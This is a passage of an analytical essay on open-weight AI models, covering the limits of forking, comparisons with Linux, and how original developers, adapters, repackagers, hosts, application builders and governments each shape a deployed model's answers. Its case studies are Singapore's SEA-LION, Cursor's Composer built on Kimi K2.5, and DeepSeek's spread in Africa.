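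Even a successful merge would help only until the next generation of Qwen, which Alibaba trains from scratch. The hospital could contribute its training examples instead, but these are patient records, which it is not allowed to share.

Nobel and colleagues argue that open weights do not allow true forks either. Apple could build Darwin, the core of its operating systems, from earlier open-source projects because it had their source code, but someone with only the weights of Llama 2 could not have built Llama 3. They compare this to trying to work out a cake's ingredients and recipe from the finished cake.

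Parts of Nobel and colleagues' argument now look too strong. They say it is impossible to change a model's architecture with the weights alone, but Nvidia has since turned Llama 3.3 70B into a 49-billion-parameter model by removing or replacing some of its layers and retraining the result. Others have given models entirely new tokenizers. But these projects start from a trained model and use further training to recover the performance lost in the changes. They don't give outsiders a way to produce the next, much stronger generation, which was their main point.

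Some outside work does return in other forms. Alibaba adopted the tool-call format that Nous Research had used for its own derivatives. Moonshot built Kimi K2 on a design close to DeepSeek-V3's, which DeepSeek had described in a public report. Users also report faults, and researchers publish training methods that any developer can use. Open-model developers therefore share ideas much as programmers share code. However, the original developer decides which ideas to use, and outsiders must wait for the next training run to see the result.

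### The case for a "Linux of AI"

Mark Zuckerberg made the best-known case for comparing open models to Linux in a 2024 statement accompanying a Llama release. Linux started out behind the closed versions of Unix that large companies sold, but overtook them as more people used and improved it. Zuckerberg expected open models to do the same. Nobel and colleagues think the comparison "has much to recommend it". Companies can build products on an open model cheaply, without depending on OpenAI's prices or its rules for fine-tuning.

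Zuckerberg's prediction has turned out half right. Open models have become good enough for much more work, but Llama did not become AI's equivalent of Linux. Meta also kept its next leading model closed, a choice no Linux contributor could have made for the whole project.

Supporters can reply that a model is the wrong part to compare with Linux. In *Open Source Is Not a Virtue*, Mozilla.ai argues that models are temporary and that companies should own the software that chooses between them. Mozilla.ai is promoting its own program for this, but the point fits what has happened. vLLM and PyTorch resemble Linux far more closely than any model does, because they have many contributors, readable code and a neutral owner. They also make it easier to replace one model with another.

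Another answer to the objection about forks is that users don't need to fork a model if they can switch to a rival. Many Linux users have no close substitute, so the right to fork it is an important protection. But when Llama fell behind, adapter developers moved to Qwen instead of trying to continue Llama themselves. Being able to switch weakens the objection considerably, but it also makes users depend on several companies continuing to pay for expensive training runs and publish the results, which is less secure than holding the source code.

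Fully open models such as OLMo come closest to answering the objection. An outsider can correct a fault in the published data, change the design and retrain the model. If the developers accept a correction to the data, it could improve every later version, much as a Linux patch can, though each version still needs an expensive training run.

The table compares the three software projects with models such as Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi.

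| | Android | Linux | PyTorch | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns the name | Google | Linus Torvalds | The Linux Foundation | The original developer |
| Who accepts changes | Google | Maintainers, with Torvalds at the top | Maintainers, who serve as individuals | The original developer, which seldom takes outsiders' weights |
| Who pays for the work | Mostly Google | Many companies | Meta, chipmakers and others | The original developer |
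| What adapters must publish | Only changes to the Linux kernel | The source of any kernel they distribute | Nothing | Usually nothing |
| What a fork loses | Google's apps, closed interfaces and early access to code | Other companies' drivers and maintenance | Shared work on new features, chips and libraries | Improvements that need a new large training run |
| What happened when someone left | Huawei lost sales abroad and built its own system; Amazon returned to Google's Android for new tablets | Google rejoined after two years; copies of RHEL survived | Huawei built an alternative but still supports PyTorch | Many adapter developers moved from Llama to Qwen |
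| Where the comparison with open models holds | One company develops each version in private | Nobody can take back a copy | One company can start a project that its rivals then use | – |
| Where it fails | Open models need no equivalent of the Play Store | Outsiders can't jointly write the next version of a model | A foundation would need the data and money to train new versions | – |

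## Who decides how a deployed open model behaves

An open model's original developer cannot change a copy that someone else has downloaded. Most users still don't control how the model behaves, because they reach it through other companies, each of which can change its answers.

### The path of one answer

Suppose a customer in Jakarta asks a bank's chatbot, in Indonesian, how to dispute a card payment. Alibaba trained the base model, so it chose the training text, the tokenizer and the model's initial behavior, such as what to refuse. An adapter developer trained the model further on Southeast Asian languages. A repackager compressed the weights to run on cheaper chips, and a hosting company loaded the compressed copy and set how random its answers could be. The bank added its own rules on disputed payments, a filter for offensive language and hidden instructions to discuss only banking,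 while the customer chose only the question.

| Who | What they can change | Can the next party see it? | Can the next party reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original developer | Training data, tokenizer, refusals, opinions | Only by testing, since the data usually stays private | Refusals and tone, often cheaply; missing knowledge, only with documents or more training |
| Adapter developer | Anything that further training can change | Yes, if it names the base model and publishes its weights | Yes, by returning to the base model |
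| Repackager | Bits per weight, file format, chat template | Usually, though the effects need testing | Yes, by downloading the original |
| Hosting company | Bits per weight, randomness, hidden instructions, filters, the version it runs | Often not | Yes, by changing hosts or running the weights |
| Application builder | Instructions, documents, tools, filters, choice of model | Seldom | Only by using another application |
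| User | The question, and any settings the application offers | – | – |
| State | What the law lets any of the others do | Laws are public, but informal pressure is not | Depends on the country |

The bank has final control over which answers its customers see, since its filter can delete any of them. But Alibaba's choices have the widest effect, because they carry over into every model that others build on Qwen, while the bank's choices affect only its own customers.

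Governments can influence how an open model behaves at several points. China's rules on political content affect Alibaba's models before anyone abroad downloads them. A government can also pay for a model, as Singapore does, or order hosts and application builders on its territory to block certain answers. It has much less power over a copy on somebody's own machine in another country.

### Repackagers

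In the count by Longpre and colleagues, lmstudio-community was the largest repackager, with 16.4% of downloads of recent models in the year to August 2025. Most laptops can't hold a large model at full size, so the group makes smaller copies for LM Studio, a program for running models on a personal computer. Another group, comfy, does similar work for an image-generation program, and mlx-community does it for Apple's chips. Among the most popular models, compressed ones rose from 3.8% of downloads in 2024 to 12.2% in 2025.

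Repackagers decide how many bits to keep for each weight, which chat template to include and which models to convert first. They rarely intend to change a model's answers, but compression can change them. For example, Perplexity's retrained Llama began refusing political questions again when compressed to 8 bits per weight.

File names usually include the base model and the number of bits, and the original remains on the same website. But people who need a 4-bit copy because the original is too large for their laptop can't run both to compare them. They rely on the repackager's competence, or on other users to notice faults.

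Longpre and colleagues compare groups such as lmstudio-community to cloud providers, because both turn large models into something people can use. But these groups have less power over their users. A cloud company can raise prices or cut off a customer, whereas lmstudio-community gives away files that anyone with the original weights and a suitable computer could recreate.

### Hosts that serve the same weights

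A host can leave the weights alone and still change the answers. The model gives each possible next token a score, *s*. The host's software then divides the scores by a number called the temperature, *T*, and makes each token's probability proportional to

*e*^(*s*/*T*).

Suppose only two tokens are plausible and their scores differ by 1. At a temperature of 1, the model picks the higher-scoring token 73% of the time. At 0.5, it does so 88% of the time, so its answers vary less.

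Hosts can also lower the score of any token that has already appeared, to reduce repetition. *API-TAIL* (2026), a paper from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, notes that one model developer's own service lowers these scores by about 1.5. At a temperature of 1, that cuts a repeated token's odds to less than a quarter of what they were. Hosts usually don't document these settings. *API-TAIL* also classified 36 hosted versions of two open models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma 4 31B. Ten ran the weights in a 4-bit format, inserted the host's own instructions or ignored the temperature the customer requested.

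A host's choices can affect the model's quality. *Token Arena* (Gao, Wang and Yu, 2026) compared 19 services offering OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at prices from $0.20 to $0.65 per million tokens. Thirteen ran the model at 16 bits, and six ran 8-bit or "Turbo" versions. Those six scored 5.5 points lower on MATH-500 and 9 points lower on AIME 2025, though the latter gap is fewer than three of the test's 30 problems. OpenAI published most of the model's weights in a 4-bit format, so 8 bits should have been enough to hold them. The loss more likely came from how the hosts converted or ran the model.

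A host's answers can differ from those of a reference copy of the same model without being worse. *DiFR* (2025) describes a test that sent the same 2,000 prompts to five hosts of Llama 3.1 8B with the temperature at zero, which removes deliberate randomness. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra diverged more from the researchers' own copy than the other two did. The paper cautions that the cause could be heavy compression or something harmless, such as a different chat template.

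The damage is clearer with tool calls. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes a test that sent 4,000 requests to Moonshot's official service for Kimi K2. The model made 1,286 tool calls, all in the correct format. The published weights, run on vLLM, did so badly on the same test that the post calls the result "broken". A company that tried only the vLLM version might have concluded that Kimi was a poor model.

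Moonshot AI investigated after users reported odd benchmark scores. According to its *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, many of these users had used the wrong sampling settings, but differences between Moonshot's own service and other hosts were also widespread. Moonshot released a set of tests that anyone can run on a host. The full set takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight Nvidia H20 chips each. Moonshot also promised a public ranking of hosts, and it gives hosts early access to new models so that they can check their software.

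These measures give Moonshot back some influence over copies it can't control, because hosts will want to rank well. Moonshot also sells access to Kimi, so it benefits when rival hosts look unreliable. But customers can run the tests themselves, and the vLLM post shows the problem was real.

A dishonest host could also send some requests to a cheaper model. The method in *API-TAIL* can often detect this. The auditor runs the advertised model locally, measures how unlikely that model would be to give each of the host's answers, and adjusts for the host's likely temperature. If too many answers still seem too unlikely, that suggests the host used a substitute. The researchers simulated hosts that replaced one answer in ten. With 200 requests, costing less than 16 cents, they caught at least 69% of these hosts in 13 of 16 combinations of models and settings. In one combination, with the previous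 version of Qwen as the substitute, they caught none.

These were simulations and don't show that any real host cheats. The method also requires the model's weights, so customers of a closed model can't run it themselves. Open weights therefore give users a way to hold hosts to account, even if they normally rent the model.

### Singapore's SEA-LION

SEA-LION is a family of language models for Southeast Asia from AI Singapore, the country's national AI programme. Its first models, in 2023, were small, and AI Singapore trained them from scratch. It later built on other developers' models. *SEA-LION*, a paper on the project, describes further training of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B on up to 200 billion tokens. Southeast Asian languages made up 55% of the training data, English 25% and computer code 20%.

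In November 2025 AI Singapore adopted Qwen, which TechNode's *Singapore's national AI program drops Meta model and switches to Alibaba's Qwen* (2025) describes as a move away from Meta. According to AI Singapore's model card, *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4-32B-IT*, the team continued pre-training Qwen3-32B in English and Southeast Asian languages, then did its own post-training.

The additional text was small compared with what Alibaba had used. Computer Weekly reports over 100 billion Southeast Asian tokens, against 36 trillion for the base model:

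100 billion ÷ 36 trillion ≈ 0.3%.

That share understates AI Singapore's influence in the languages it cares about, because it chose text specifically in those languages. But it shows how much of the model's general knowledge and reasoning came from Alibaba. Alibaba also helped adapt the model. Alibaba Cloud's *Alibaba Qwen powers AI Singapore latest LLM* credits Alibaba with technical support for post-training, and AI Singapore with the regional data, optimisation and evaluation.

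AI Singapore kept Qwen's tokenizer, so Alibaba's choices still determine how many tokens a Thai or Burmese sentence takes. It did so again in version 4.5, which starts from Qwen3.6-27B. According to AI Singapore's *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4.5-27B-IT*, the team post-trained that version using model merging and distillation from another model's token probabilities. Both methods are easier when the models share a tokenizer, which gives AI Singapore another reason to stay with Qwen.

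AI Singapore doesn't control what Alibaba puts into the next Qwen model, but it has changed base models several times. Its regional text and its tests for Southeast Asian languages are useful with any base, so it can choose whichever suits it best at the time. It publishes version 4 of its model under Apache 2.0, which lets a bank or a ministry run, examine and further modify it.

### Cursor's Composer

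Cursor, an American company that makes an AI coding tool, changed its base model much more. It launched Composer 2 in March 2026 as its own model, without mentioning any other developer. VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model* describes how an outside programmer routed Cursor's traffic through a debugging server and found the model's identifier within hours. The base was Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Cursor's co-founder Aman Sanger admitted that not mentioning Kimi had been a mistake, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech*.

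Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) confirms the choice and gives the reasons. Cursor compared base models on programming knowledge, efficiency and how well they predicted its own code. It then trained Kimi K2.5 further on text consisting mainly of code. Finally, it updated all the model's weights through reinforcement learning on programming tasks, in a close copy of the software its customers use.

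Cursor also rewarded good coding style and clear communication, and penalised habits such as writing a to-do list and leaving items unfinished. When the model began putting long passages of reasoning into code comments, Cursor could add a reward to discourage it. For Composer 2.5, a later version from the same base, Cursor used hints to correct specific mistakes. If the model tried to use a tool that didn't exist, for example, Cursor inserted a reminder of the available tools just before the mistake. It then trained the model to behave as if the reminder were there, according to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*.

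Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice-president, said that about a quarter of the computing behind Composer 2 came from the base model. For Composer 2.5, Cursor's *Composer* page attributes 85% of the computing to Cursor's additional training, almost six times as much as Moonshot used for the base model (85 ÷ 15 ≈ 5.7).

The amount of computing is still only a rough measure of who shaped the model. Reinforcement learning uses a great deal of computing on attempts at tasks, and these tasks concerned programming. Practice at fixing software does little to change a model's answers about Chinese politics, so Composer's could still resemble Kimi's, although this hardly matters for a coding tool.

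| | gpt-oss-120B through a host | Qwen-SEA-LION-v4 | Composer 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training after the base model | None | About 0.3% as many tokens as the base | 85% of all computing |
| Who shaped its manners most | OpenAI | Alibaba and AI Singapore | Cursor |
| How users learn the base model | The service lists it | The name includes it | Cursor states it, after omitting it for Composer 2 |
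| Can users download it? | Yes | Yes | No |

Composer's users have far less control than Cursor had. Kimi's open weights let Cursor change the model, but Cursor did not have to give its users the same freedom. They can use Composer only through Cursor's products, and Cursor describes releasing improved versions several times a day, trained on how real users respond. A team that has tested one version therefore can't keep a frozen copy of it.

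In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces, Moonshot congratulated Cursor and said that Cursor used Kimi through the hosting company Fireworks under an authorised commercial partnership. So Cursor relied on another company to host the model and the training, even though the weights were open.

Cursor then found a way to stop using other developers' base models. SpaceX bought Cursor, giving it access to what Cursor calls the largest fleet of AI chips in the world. The Decoder's *Cursor announces its own AI model, a new Git platform* reports that the two companies were training a new model from scratch, with ten to twenty times as much computing power as earlier Cursor models. On 30 November 2026 Cursor became Grok Build, named after SpaceX's Grok models. *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (Bonifacic, 2026) notes that Cursor kept its agent harness, the software that gives a model its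 tools and instructions. Cursor could change the model without replacing this software.

### The right to modify and the means to do it

Kimi K2.5's licence lets almost anyone do what Cursor did, but few have the money. The earlier training-cost rule, 6 × *N* × *D*, gives a rough estimate of the computing each project needed. SEA-LION version 4 has 32 billion weights, so training it on 100 billion more tokens took about 1.9 × 10²² calculations, which would cost roughly $33,000 at DeepSeek's price per calculation. Alibaba's original training on 36 trillion tokens would cost about $12 million at the same price.

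Composer 2.5 required much more. Kimi K2.5 uses 32 billion weights per token, and Moonshot trained it on roughly 30 trillion tokens, counting those used to train Kimi K2. That comes to about 5.8 × 10²⁴ calculations. If this was 15% of Composer 2.5's total, Cursor's 85% would have cost about $56 million. Both estimates leave out staff and failed experiments, and reinforcement learning may cost more per calculation than ordinary training. Still, the difference between them shows that modifying an open model can cost as little as a small grant or as much as a major investment.

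AI Singapore probably found it easier to pay for chips than to collect good text in languages that have little of it online, find speakers who could judge the answers, and employ people who knew how to train a model without damaging its other abilities. A small country could rent the chips within a day but might need years to build such a team. Cursor also had an advantage that is hard to buy, because many programmers used its product and showed by their reactions which answers helped.

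Most people who download open models seem to work on a much smaller scale. Longpre and colleagues found that the average size of downloaded models grew from 827 million parameters in 2023 to 20.8 billion in 2025, while the median grew only from 326 million to 406 million. They take this as a sign of growing inequality between a few users with powerful machines and everyone else. But some of the gap exists because models for searching documents or recognising speech can be small and still work well.

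People who lack the means to modify a model may still benefit when others are allowed to. A Thai school can use SEA-LION without training anything, and a company that disliked DeepSeek's censorship could download Perplexity's modified version, R1 1776. In both cases, another organization had the skill and money to adapt the model. But these users depend on finding a developer whose aims match their own, and on that developer continuing the work when a new base model appears.

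### DeepSeek in Africa

A customer who rents a model from a cloud company gets few of these benefits. OODA Loop's *DeepSeek's surge in Africa reveals China's AI power grab* describes Huawei selling access to DeepSeek in Africa together with its own storage and cloud computing. DeepSeek is attractive because it costs much less than OpenAI's models and runs on cheaper hardware. Huawei opened a data centre in South Africa in 2019, and African Business' *Caution urged as Chinese AI takes root in Africa* (2025) cites the company's claim that its cloud business there had grown more than sixteenfold by 2024.

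Many people get DeepSeek through their phones. Microsoft estimated DeepSeek's market share at 11% to 14% in Ethiopia, Zimbabwe, Uganda, Niger and many other African countries. According to ClickOrlando's *DeepSeek's AI gains traction in developing nations, Microsoft report says* (2026), its popularity in many places was associated with being the default chatbot on phones from Huawei and other Chinese companies. Microsoft warned that open-source AI could extend Chinese influence where Western platforms can't easily operate. Microsoft competes with DeepSeek and Huawei, so it has a reason to stress the danger.

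How much influence this gives Chinese companies depends on how people get the model:

| How a user in Uganda might get DeepSeek | Who can change its answers later | What leaving involves |
|---|---|---|
| Default chatbot on a phone | DeepSeek or the phone maker | Installing another chatbot |
| Huawei's cloud | Huawei | Moving stored data and software to another cloud |
| Another company's cloud | That company | The same, though the customer can keep the same model |
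| The user's own servers | Only the user | Replacing the model, but not the servers |

Alberto Lemma, an economist at the Overseas Development Institute in London, told African Business that Chinese companies expand commercially in the hope of eventually influencing politics in the countries where they invest. He was judging the companies' aims in investing in data centres, not anything DeepSeek's models have done. Data centres do give Huawei leverage, because a customer with years of records in its cloud would find it expensive to leave, whether the model it used was Chinese or American.

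Open weights weaken Huawei's position somewhat. A customer who dislikes its prices can run the same DeepSeek model elsewhere, while a customer of a closed model would need the developer's agreement to do so. But another cloud may be slower, more expensive or outside the country, and buying enough chips to run a large DeepSeek model costs hundreds of thousands of dollars. Meinhardt and colleagues point out that open models can run on any "sufficiently resourced infrastructure", a condition that many organisations can't meet.

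### Whether local control amounts to sovereignty

Supporters of open models argue that a country that holds the weights controls its own AI. Their argument is good when the alternative is a closed foreign service, whose supplier could switch off or alter the model, perhaps on its government's orders. A German hospital that runs Qwen on its own servers avoids that risk and also keeps patient data on site.

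CFG warns that Chinese open models can replace one dependence with another. This still applies to the model's contents, because the hospital may not know which subjects Qwen avoids or answers with a bias. But the warning is too broad if it means that downloaded and rented models are equally risky, because the hospital can test a downloaded copy for as long as it likes without the supplier changing it.

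Local control lets a country decide where a model runs, who sees the data and when the model changes. Controlling the opinions and information in its answers takes more work, because somebody must look for problems in every language that matters and then retrain the model or supply better documents. Singapore has a programme that can do much of this. A ministry that only downloads the weights has the same legal right to change the model, but in practice it accepts most of Alibaba's decisions.

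A country could avoid inheriting another developer's choices by training its own model from scratch, as Switzerland did with Apertus. But a national model is likely to be weaker, and users may prefer a stronger foreign one. A government can require its own offices to use the national model, but it has less influence over what everyone else installs.
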